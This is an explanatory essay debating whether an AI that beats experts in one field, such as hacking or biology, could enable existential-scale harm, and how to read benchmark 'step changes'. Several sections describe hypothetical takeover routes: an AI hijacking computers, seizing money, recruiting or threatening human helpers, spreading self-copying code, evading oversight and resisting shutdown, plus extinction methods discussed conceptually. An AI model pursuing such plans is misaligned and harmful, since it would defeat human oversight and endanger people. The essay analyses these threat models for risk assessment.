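# Would an AI That Beats Human Experts in One Field Be Enough for Existential-Scale Harm? The Debate over Step Changes in AI Capability

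## The two questions and the terms they use

Computers have played chess better than any human for about twenty years. In 2006 the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to a program running on an ordinary desktop computer, and there has been no major match between a human and a computer since. The strongest program today, Stockfish, has a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, according to TechSpot. Anyone can download the 2026 release, version 19, for free, and nobody treats this as a danger.

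AI companies handle some other skills very differently. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company kept from general release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later version is available only to vetted security teams and life scientists, because other people might use its skills for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. The public gets the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit its work in those fields.

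The two cases differ in what each skill makes easier. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm." The guide compares an actor's money, materials, training and access to a ladder toward a harmful outcome, and AI can add rungs. An AI with superhuman hacking skill might weaken several of the constraints that stop an actor from causing mass death, whereas a superhuman chess engine weakens none of them.

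The debate covers two questions. The first is whether a model that surpasses specialists in a single field, such as hacking or biology, could by that alone make possible human extinction or something comparably final. The second is how to tell a real shift in what models can do from a rise in test scores. People use the same few terms when discussing both questions, but different people mean different things by them.

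### Existential-scale and catastrophic harm

Existential-scale harm is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, including permanent loss of control to AI systems. Catastrophic harm is very large but recoverable, such as thousands or millions of deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but it was catastrophic rather than existential because the world recovered.

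A recent survey shows how easily the two questions are confused. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The team, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran three anonymous rounds in which the experts read one another's reasons and could revise their answers (the Delphi method). Assuming no new safeguards from governments or companies, the experts gave an average 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome by late 2030, and a 21.0% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would. Axios covered the survey in July 2026 in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, which opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions."

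The experts were actually asked about catastrophic outcomes, defined as those that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. The Axios article also gives this definition, a few lines further down. The financial threshold looks much the easiest to meet, since Anthropic puts the present cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. An expert could give a high figure for cyberattacks without expecting any deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian "lock-in" might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and a permanent lock-in would count as existential-scale harm. A single percentage therefore covers outcomes ranging from purely financial losses to existential-scale harm.

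Estimates are far lower under a stricter cut-off. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, which would leave roughly nine in ten people alive. The tournament estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The top of that range is about one-sixtieth of the survey's headline figure, but different people answered the tournament questions, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

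Laws and company policies widen the spread further, to a range that runs from 50 deaths to the death of everyone alive, a difference of eight orders of magnitude. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses two standards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with that law among others, has nearly the same figures. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "severe harm" and sets the threshold at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2023 version of the *Preparedness Framework* used "catastrophic risk" instead and explicitly included existential risk in it. The informal word "doom" also varies in meaning. Some people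 use it for extinction and others for the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

### Which experts, which tasks, with what help

"Better than human experts" is just as imprecise, even in chess, which has exact rules and public ratings. A computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. In 1994 a program eliminated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, from an official event, though at rapid time limits, under which people make more mistakes. IBM's specialized machine Deep Blue beat him in a full match in 1997, and ordinary desktop software beat a reigning champion in 2006. Any of these years, which span eighteen years in total, could be defended as the date when computers surpassed human experts.

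The ambiguity is worse in hacking and biology. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as better than "all but the most skilled," which places it above the typical professional but below the very best. OpenAI distinguishes similar levels in its risk tiers for loss of control. At one tier, a model's impact on long, complex tasks is broadly equal to that of an expert human. At the next, the model is superior to the most expert humans on most complex projects. CSIS instead compares AI with teams of experts, crediting it with finding and exploiting software flaws at a speed and scale beyond theirs. That comparison is about volume and leaves open whether the model can find the hardest flaw.

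The choice of task matters at least as much. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of whole freelance projects. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but an exam and a job clearly require different things. The same split appears in biology. CSIS reports that by 2025 models had passed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests, yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing the multistage work. The trial measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

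A model's test score also depends on its harness, the software around it, which includes its tools, memory, prompts and number of attempts. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but they score 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research because Fable's safeguards intervene on some tasks. On a coding test in the same table, Anthropic lists Fable at an extra-high effort setting beside Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The conditions for human experts need to be specified too, since a specialist with a week and a good library can do better than one with an hour. Surpassing human experts therefore means doing better than a stated group of specialists on a stated set of tasks.

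### Four senses of "step change"

Most evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A large advance can then raise the score by only a point or two. Scores can also overstate progress, because a better harness or training on similar tasks may raise a model's score more than its usefulness. A benchmark gain is a rise in score that may not reflect an equal rise in useful ability.

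A "step change" in AI can mean any of four things. An above-trend jump is a single result higher than earlier results would predict. A change of slope is a lasting increase in how fast scores rise. A first success is a model doing a task that no model had done before. A real-world change is one that happens outside the test, such as a change in the number of attacks, in what a piece of work costs, or in who can do it.

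An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose a new model appears every six months and makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. Its score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. No early model completes any of the ten hardest tasks.

| Model | Score | Score predicted from models A to D | Hardest ten tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | – | 0 |
| B | 24 | – | 0 |
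| C | 28 | – | 0 |
| D | 32 | – | 0 |
| E | 46 | 36 | 0 |
| F | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| G | 54 | 44 | 1 |
| H | 58 | 48 | 1 |

Model E is an above-trend jump, ten points over the trend line. It does not begin a change of slope, since scores rise by four points per release both before and after it. Nobody could rule out a faster trend until F, G and H came out. E may also bring no first success, because all its extra points could come from doing reliably what earlier models did occasionally. G is the first model to succeed on the hardest tasks, but its total score is exactly what one would expect from E and F, so someone who tracks only total scores will miss that first success.

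The table doesn't record the models' effects on the world. If E's developer keeps the model in-house, little has to change outside the company. If someone else publishes a free model two years later that also scores 46, thousands of people may suddenly be able to do what one company could do before, though the benchmark will show no new record.

Announcements tend to mix these senses. Anthropic called Mythos Preview's hacking ability "a leap," citing both its benchmark lead over the company's next-best model and its discovery of flaws that had survived decades of human review. The flaws are good evidence of first successes, but neither they nor the benchmark lead is evidence about the slope.

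### The sufficiency claim

The dispute about consequences is over the sufficiency claim, which holds that in at least one field, a model that surpassed human experts would enable somebody to cause existential-scale harm, even if the model were unremarkable at everything else. Surpassing experts here means doing the whole job better than the best specialists, not only answering exam questions better. The claim doesn't extend to every field, since chess programs already beat the best players without making such harm possible.

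That "somebody" is the worst case, meaning whoever lacks only the skill in question. It might be a well-equipped laboratory or, in some scenarios, the model acting on its own. CSIS stresses that one model creates very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert and a state-led program, because each has already completed different steps toward causing harm. The harm must also depend on the model. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if nobody could have brought it about, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021, and the sufficiency claim needs a similar condition. If a government could already end civilization with its nuclear arsenal, a model that gave it another way to do so would not support the claim.

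"Possible with worst-case use" is also a long way from "likely." The probability of the harm is roughly a product:

P(harm) = P(a dangerous actor gets access) × P(that actor attempts the worst) × P(the attempt succeeds)

The sufficiency claim concerns only the last factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose access is certain, the chance of an attempt is one in a hundred, and the chance that it succeeds is one in fifty. The chance of the harm is then one in 5,000. Someone could accept these numbers and the sufficiency claim and still expect the harm never to happen. But the last factor must rest on a route to the harm that someone can describe, or the claim becomes true of almost anything.

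Rejecting the claim is not much reassurance by itself. RAND researchers who studied how AI might cause human extinction concluded that AI would need several capabilities together to do so. But today's leading models are general-purpose, and Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest model for both hacking and biology.

### Where the two questions meet

The consequences of a measurement error depend on whether the sufficiency claim is true. If one field is enough, missing a jump in that field is very dangerous, because the harm becomes possible without any further capability and there may be no second warning. A false alarm also does harm by keeping a strong tool from defenders who have not yet passed a vetting process, but a developer can reverse it. If extinction takes several capabilities, a jump in one of them is a warning that leaves time to restrict access, repair what is vulnerable and watch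 for the rest.

Developers give their own answers through capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and it then needs safeguards before release. The Critical threshold covers qualitatively new threats and requires safeguards during development as well. Anthropic also has thresholds, including for biology. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model. By that month it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The bar for severe harm is thousands of casualties, so crossing either OpenAI threshold does not show that a model could cause extinction.

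OpenAI says that some tests can show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. The company has at times treated a model as having reached a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule the possibility out. How far to take that policy depends on the sufficiency claim. The closer a single skill comes to being enough for existential-scale harm, the less proof of a jump in capability a developer can safely wait for.

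## The view that one dangerous skill can be enough

Four arguments support the claim that one dangerous skill can be enough for existential-scale harm: AI progress is uneven, some harms spread by themselves, a system strong in one skill can use it to gain others, and a developer can run millions of fast copies of one model. They come from different writers, none of whom defends the whole claim. Writers who have a single skill in mind mostly describe catastrophic harm, while those who describe extinction or permanent loss of control mostly start from a model that can do many things. The best case for the claim has to show how a single skill could lead to extinction or permanent loss of control, and most of the objections are to that step.

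### Uneven progress

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that the first society-wide dangers from AI should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and "mediocre everywhere else." This conclusion depends on two premises. Models must become superhuman at some things while they lag well behind people at others, and expertise alone must be enough for disaster in a few fields. A malicious biologist, for example, would need only a model with powerful biological skills. The article is responding to people who dismiss AI disasters because they think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost everything a human can, is far away or too vague to worry about.

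The premise that AI progress is uneven has good support. Albanie and Dafoe, of Google DeepMind, say leading models perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner expects models to meet different definitions of AGI at very different times. She notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

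But uneven progress doesn't have to produce a model with only one strength. Anthropic's strongest model for hacking is also its strongest for biology, and such models are weak at scattered tasks, many of them harmless. A specialized biology model would fit Transformer's description better than a leading chatbot does.

Transformer's article also makes its case about "societal-scale" risks, not existential ones, and it concedes that loss of control depends on AGI. Apart from biology, its main examples of deliberate misuse are large cyberattacks and a non-expert building a dirty bomb, which would contaminate only a district.

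The record so far seems to count against even this modest version. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) lists chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and weather forecasting as fields in which AI had overtaken the best humans by February 2026. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, add protein structure prediction. None of these systems caused a disaster. One reply, based on Transformer's wording, is that the claim covers only dangerous fields, and these were not dangerous.

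The reply is convincing for games and weather, provided that "dangerous" is defined independently of whether harm has already occurred. If people called a field dangerous only after something terrible had happened in it, no evidence could count against the claim. CSIS avoids this problem by testing whether a skill weakens a constraint on causing harm, and chess clearly fails that test.

Protein structure prediction is a harder case because it is close to a field widely regarded as dangerous. Chemistry is another hard case. Hendrycks and colleagues report that in 2022 researchers turned a drug-design system toward toxic molecules and got 40,000 candidates within six hours, though these existed only on a computer. In both fields the software surpassed people at one step and left the later steps about as hard as before. These examples don't refute the claim that one dangerous skill can be enough,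 because that claim is about a model that does the whole job better than the best specialists. But doing the whole job takes a far broader skill than predicting structures or proposing molecules.

### Harms that spread by themselves

A pathogen keeps spreading with no further effort from the person who released it, unlike a dirty bomb, which does its damage once. Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Defenders have to organize detection, vaccines and treatment across huge numbers of people, and much of the damage happens before they can.

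One success is therefore enough for the attacker, and the number of possible attackers matters a great deal. If N people are able to carry out an attack, and each has a small, independent chance p of doing so in a given year, then:

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then about 3% a year. If AI raised the number of able people a hundredfold, to three million, the chance would be about 95%.

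This example assumes that the newcomers would be no more inclined to attack than today's specialists, but Amodei thinks they would be. Someone with the skill to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the discipline to learn how. An AI that walks people through the work would give a virologist's ability to loners who have less to lose.

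Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, that unskilled attackers may never want to use the ability. A biological attack could take months of patient work, might infect the attacker, and cannot easily single out particular victims. He replies that ideologically motivated terrorists do invest time and effort, and that a rare motive "only has to materialize once." That is a good reply if the question is whether a major attack will eventually happen. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of one over a few years, with deaths potentially in the millions or more.

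An attacker who wants a pandemic has to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attempt. The advantage shifts to defenders if the attacker wants extinction, because the attacker then has to reach practically everyone and defenders have to keep only one viable population alive. The Black Death killed perhaps 200 million people, which Hendrycks and colleagues equate to four billion today, and humanity recovered. But they argue that designers could make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible than any natural one, and they consider engineered pandemics a possible existential threat. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who has written scenarios of AI catastrophe, asked two biologists about his scenario involving an engineered virus. They leaned toward thinking it infeasible, but thought other routes might lead to a virus that killed 1% to 10% of the world's population, or roughly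 80 to 800 million people. The prospect of survivors is one reason RAND's researchers set four conditions for extinction instead of one.

Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life that could, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror organism's molecules would have the opposite handedness. Existing enzymes might be unable to break it down, so it could spread unchecked. Amodei cites a 2024 report by scientists who thought mirror bacteria might be feasible within one to a few decades, and he suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI could make them possible sooner. This example comes closer than any other to supporting the claim that one dangerous skill can be enough, since expertise in a single field could lead to extinction. But the biology is very uncertain, and Amodei was writing in January 2026 about an AI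 "far more capable" than any that then existed.

Software can also spread by itself. Amodei worries less about hacking than about biology, because cyberattacks kill far fewer people and defenders have some hope of keeping up. Steinhardt, by contrast, found a runaway computer virus more plausible than an engineered pandemic. In his scenario, a government builds an AI that copies itself from machine to machine, and some copies lose the restrictions on what they can attack. The virus then keeps finding ways into every new device people build, locking humanity out of digital technology for good. A security researcher he consulted was unsure whether any attack could still infect a large fraction of the world's computers. The virus would also have to stay ahead of every defender indefinitely, since otherwise people would rebuild and the harm would be catastrophic but recoverable.

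### Turning one skill into others

A model with one great skill might use it to gain others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system that could improve its own intelligence could give itself the other five. A system that could only strategize might work out a plan for becoming more intelligent. Bostrom concluded that a system could start with any of several small subsets of the six and eventually gain the rest.

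To have a superpower in Bostrom's sense, a system must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, according to *Superintelligence 8*, the guide for an online reading group on his book. A model that found software flaws better than the world's ten best hackers would be "better than human experts" in the usual sense but still fall far short of Bostrom's standard. His argument therefore starts from a stronger premise than the sufficiency claim does.

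An AI with one superhuman skill could use it to get things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money, computing power and other people's help, and then use those to gain other skills. A participant in *Superintelligence 8* described a system that gets funds through hacking or economic skill, then uses them, together with roughly human-level social skill, to get AI researchers to help it improve. AI research is the shortest way from one skill to many. The table follows a model whose only superhuman skill is hacking.

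| Step | What the step takes | Is hacking skill enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter other people's computers | Finding and exploiting flaws | Yes |
| Run copies of itself there | Software engineering and a lot of hardware | Partly |
| Take money | Access to accounts | Yes |
| Keep the money and spend it | Understanding of banks, law and business | No |
| Win people's help | Persuasion and judgment of character | No |
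| Gain the missing skills | AI research, or researchers willing to do it | No |
| Survive once people notice | Long-range planning against opponents | No |

Even the computing step would be difficult. Steinhardt estimated that running about 2,500 copies of an advanced model at human speed in a data center would take about 10^18 operations per second. Engineers told him that a network of hijacked home computers would be about a thousand times less efficient, so running the same copies there would take about 10^21. His largest estimate of such a network's computing power was just under 10^20, roughly a tenth of the requirement, though he thought a very capable hacker might be able to make up the difference.

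An AI that was only good at making money would face a different difficulty, because money has value only as long as other people honor it. In *Superintelligence 8*, one participant feared an AI that could do nothing except trade shares but was good enough at it to make trillions of dollars. Another replied that people would close the stock markets before they tolerated that. A third was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, since it would know how to deal with the physical world. People could easily cut off an AI's income if it came from one narrow skill, and the AI would lack the broader skills needed to find another source.

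The objection is that an AI would need general ability to convert one skill into broader power, and the argument was meant to work without general ability. Bostrom partly agreed. He thought that building a machine with any one superpower was probably as hard as building general AI, and that even an AI specialized in engineering might need wide abilities to interpret requests, obtain materials and cope with surprises. But he allowed for an exception, an AI specialized in molecular design that produced a technology powerful enough to do almost anything.

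Whether one skill is enough depends largely on whether intelligence is one thing or many. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* accuses Bostrom of shifting between meanings of the word, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity that varies along a single dimension. If a single quantity lay behind all skills, great strength in one would be good evidence of strength in the others, and conversion would need little further argument. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, denies that Bostrom relies on such a quantity. It leaves open whether a system's other abilities would keep pace with one that improved explosively or lag far behind. Davis also questioned whether greater intelligence brings greater power. He pointed out that elephants do not rule over mice, and that brains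 grew much larger and more complex long before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power.

Conversion still works better than the objection suggests, because the missing skills need only be ordinary. The sufficiency claim describes a model that is "unremarkable" outside its one field, which could mean either useless or average. A model that was useless at everything except hacking would stop at the fourth row of the table. One that was superhuman at hacking and about as good as an average office worker at the rest might get through several more rows. But it would also be a fairly general system, so its success would show that one superhuman skill can be enough only when many human-level skills accompany it.

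### Numbers and speed

A model that matches people without surpassing them could still be dangerous if there were enough of it. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has just trained one can immediately run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes a system that takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run:

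10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year with the computation used for training. Karnofsky compares this number to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and to more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and multiply further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a similar image from Amodei, who asks readers to picture 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

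Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, reached a smaller number by extrapolating from real models. The computation used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could instead have produced about 9 × 10^11 tokens (words or pieces of words). Steinhardt puts human thought at about 500 tokens a minute, which makes this about 3,400 years of thinking. He expected training runs in 2030 to use 33,000 times more computation. The computation needed to run a model grows only with the square root of the computation used to train it, so the number of tokens a training run's computation could produce also grows with the square root, or about 180-fold. That gives roughly 620,000 years. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for the computation used to train it, and correcting for this gives 2.5 million years. After allowing for a shortage of training text, he settled on 1.8 million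 years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

Steinhardt also expected the copies to work five times as fast as people, so that each would do a year's work in 73 days. A developer could instead run fewer but faster copies. Making each copy k² times faster cuts total output by a factor of k, so with k = 5 the copies would run 25 times faster, at 125 times human speed. Steinhardt concludes that 360,000 agents could then each do a year's work in three days.

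The last figure would require about 25 times as many machines as the first, because it fits the same total computation into three days instead of 73. On the original machines, three days would yield only about 14,400 years of work. That is still an enormous amount, equal to what 14,400 people would do in a year.

The size of the training run explains only part of the gap between Steinhardt's total and Karnofsky's. Karnofsky assumes a run a hundred times larger, which under the square-root rule allows only ten times as much work. Steinhardt's method would then give about 18 million copies, still far fewer than Karnofsky's 300 million. The argument is weak support for the sufficiency claim because Karnofsky assumes a system that can do roughly anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Large numbers of such systems are alarming, but copying a narrower system multiplies only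 the skills it already has.

Steinhardt lists three limits on his digital workforce: its skills differ from ours, experiments take time and money, and the copies would get stuck without regular human direction. These limits matter least in mathematics and hacking, where software can quickly check whether a proof or an attack works. They matter more in laboratory biology, because even an AI that thinks at 125 times human speed has to wait for cells to grow.

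His best reply to the objection about missing skills is that copies of a model can share what they learn. He estimates that a million copies learning in parallel would gain about 2,500 years of experience a day. A model that talked with a million users at once would gather more experience of people in an hour than anyone does in a lifetime. Running many copies might therefore help a model broaden its skills as well as use them. This works best where the model can practise easily and get quick feedback, as it can in conversation but not in running a secret laboratory or outlasting a hostile government.

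Steinhardt's catastrophe scenarios suggest that he does not think numbers are enough. He invented a stronger model for them, "GPT2030++," by adding human-level planning, decision-making and understanding of the world to the superhuman skills in his original forecast. He gave each of the four scenarios a 3% to 20% chance of being possible, which is different from the chance that it would happen. In one, the model spreads to thousands of machines, disrupts power grids and communications, and gathers a small army of drones, but even then he does not claim that humanity would lose.

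### Human accomplices

People could supply the abilities a narrow model lacks. Bostrom thought a single pliable helper might be enough for a superintelligent system to act in the physical world. Karnofsky expects AIs to use persuasion, payment or threats to recruit allies, who would rent computers and property for them. This is also part of his answer to the objection that people could switch off the servers.

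In those examples the AI is in charge and needs considerable social skill to find its helpers. The argument is stronger when people are in charge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that AI becomes an existential danger when one system combines advanced capability, the ability to plan, and an understanding of what it could do with power. But human planners already have the last two, so an AI they direct would need only the first. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, could not plan, but the people behind it spent years preparing the attack. A government with a model that was better at hacking than any human specialist could use it against rival states and domestic opponents until nobody could remove that government. Most people would survive, but permanent rule over everyone by a small group would still be existential-scale harm.

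This version needs neither conversion nor a general model. It also fits the sufficiency claim's "somebody," who has everything except the skill in question. Its weakness is that very few people fit that description. The argument about self-spreading harms relied on millions of unskilled people, any one of whom might attack, but those people cannot provide the laboratories, long-term planning and secretive organization that the accomplices must contribute. The groups that can are mostly states. States have more to lose from a pandemic that would reach their own citizens, so they are more likely to want lasting power than extinction.

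Relying on human accomplices is also hard to combine with the argument from numbers. Steinhardt guessed that the model he forecast for 2030 would need human direction every several hours. A small conspiracy could not direct 1.8 million copies that often, and a large one would be hard to hide. If the copies could direct themselves, they would have much of the general ability that the accomplices were supposed to supply.

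A government that wanted permanent power would need obedient soldiers, police and officials, and some way to deal with nuclear-armed rivals. The claim that one dangerous skill can be enough holds here only if the government already has all of these and could not succeed without the model's hacking skill.

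## The view that extinction needs several capabilities at once

Extinction, like permanent rule by one government, may require many capabilities. Several writers think it would, and that the best expertise in one field would supply only a small part of them. Three researchers at the American research organization RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, make the most detailed case for this view in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025).

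### RAND's three scenarios

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity," and then tried to prove it wrong. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people seemed too adaptable, too numerous and too scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. To disprove the hypothesis, a scenario had to end in the death of every human being, so the collapse of society was not enough. The researchers asked whether an AI could succeed and did not consider whether it would try.

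The RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, lists the three routes to nuclear use that they examined. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control without authorization. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world's nine arsenals, Vermeer expects some people would survive. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

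The team could neither establish that engineered pandemics were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of today's 8.3 billion people would still leave about 830,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to infect everyone and kill 99.99994% of them. He believes engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infect. The harder problem for an attacker is that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find and kill them after the society that kept it running had collapsed.

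The scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis was deliberate overheating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But industry can already make far more powerful greenhouse gases, and Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world produces each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear what AI would add. The chemistry is already known, so even a model that surpassed every living chemist would not provide what an attacker mainly lacks, which is factories and a way to keep an enormous industrial project secret.

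RAND's survival figures probably understate the danger in one respect, because they cover each method separately. RAND acknowledges that an attacker could combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, also says that some past cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened now.

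### Four conditions, and who could meet them

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the physical systems that would do the killing, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these four capabilities would fail to cause extinction. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

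Expertise in one field meets very few of the conditions on this list. A model that surpassed the best virologists at designing pathogens would not gain a motive, a laboratory, accomplices or a power supply. Hacking skill would meet more of them, since it could let a model control some machines and hide what it did there. But nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, points out in a September 2026 CNN article republished by Scripps News. Even Stuxnet had to enter Iran's facilities on a USB drive. So a superhuman hacker would meet only part of the condition on physical control, and would still need human help to reach the best-protected systems.

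Human accomplices would fill only some of these gaps. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that any harm a rogue AI might do is likely to come much earlier from a "rogue human" with AI's assistance. Such a person would already want to cause the harm, and might have money and accomplices. But human attackers depend on food, electricity and medicine, which would run out as everyone else died, and they would still have to reach the last isolated survivors. RAND's conclusion also applies to human attackers: extinction is implausible unless some actor seeks it, and even that actor would face severe constraints.

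A more serious weakness is that the four conditions come from only three scenarios. The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to those three. Mirror life, a hypothetical organism that existing enzymes might be unable to break down, is one possibility outside them. If it spread through every ecosystem, nobody would have to track down survivors, and an AI would not need to outlast the people who maintained it. Even an intent to cause extinction might be unnecessary, since a laboratory could release the organism by accident. The science of mirror life is too uncertain to refute RAND, but the four conditions are better supported for the scenarios RAND studied than as a general rule.

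### Extinction or loss of control

The Observatory's main objection is that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take over. It cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The same proportion of today's world population would be about 1.1 million, whereas extinction in RAND's sense requires more than eight billion deaths.

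According to the reply, there would be "no hurry" after a takeover. An AI in permanent control could order people to build whatever it lacked, even if that took centuries. RAND's conditions would then no longer have to hold at the same time. An AI that needed human upkeep to survive could keep people alive to do the work until robots replaced them.

Rotterdam supports the claim that a small show of force can bring about a surrender, although the German army had already invaded. The occupation ended after five years, when outside armies defeated Germany, so the example does not show that the resulting control would last. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside army, but it would have to prevent every later revolt, every rival AI and every failure of its own machinery.

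A reader objected that the reply changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction. The objection holds for RAND's scientific question, but Vermeer also draws a policy conclusion. He argues against halting AI development to avoid an uncertain catastrophe, and a risk of permanent loss of control would matter to that decision even if extinction were impossible.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as existential. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose using the word mainly for extinction, because most of the public debate is about extinction. Under that definition, RAND addressed the whole question. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, instead distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and insist that each needs its own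 argument. Existential-scale harm includes permanent loss of control, which does not require two of RAND's conditions.

| RAND's condition for extinction | Is it needed for permanent loss of control? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | No. Any aim that power would serve is enough |
| Control of physical systems | Partly. Obedient people could operate them |
| Persuasion and concealment | Yes, at least until resistance is hopeless |
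| Survival without human upkeep | No. Living people could do the upkeep |

Loss of control also takes several abilities. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of it. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The loss of control would also have to be permanent, and as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

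Researchers can doubt that AI could kill everyone and still plan for a rogue system that threatens governments, as RAND's later work shows. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran four exercises in which a simulated US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A month later, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered responses as drastic as shutting down the internet worldwide.

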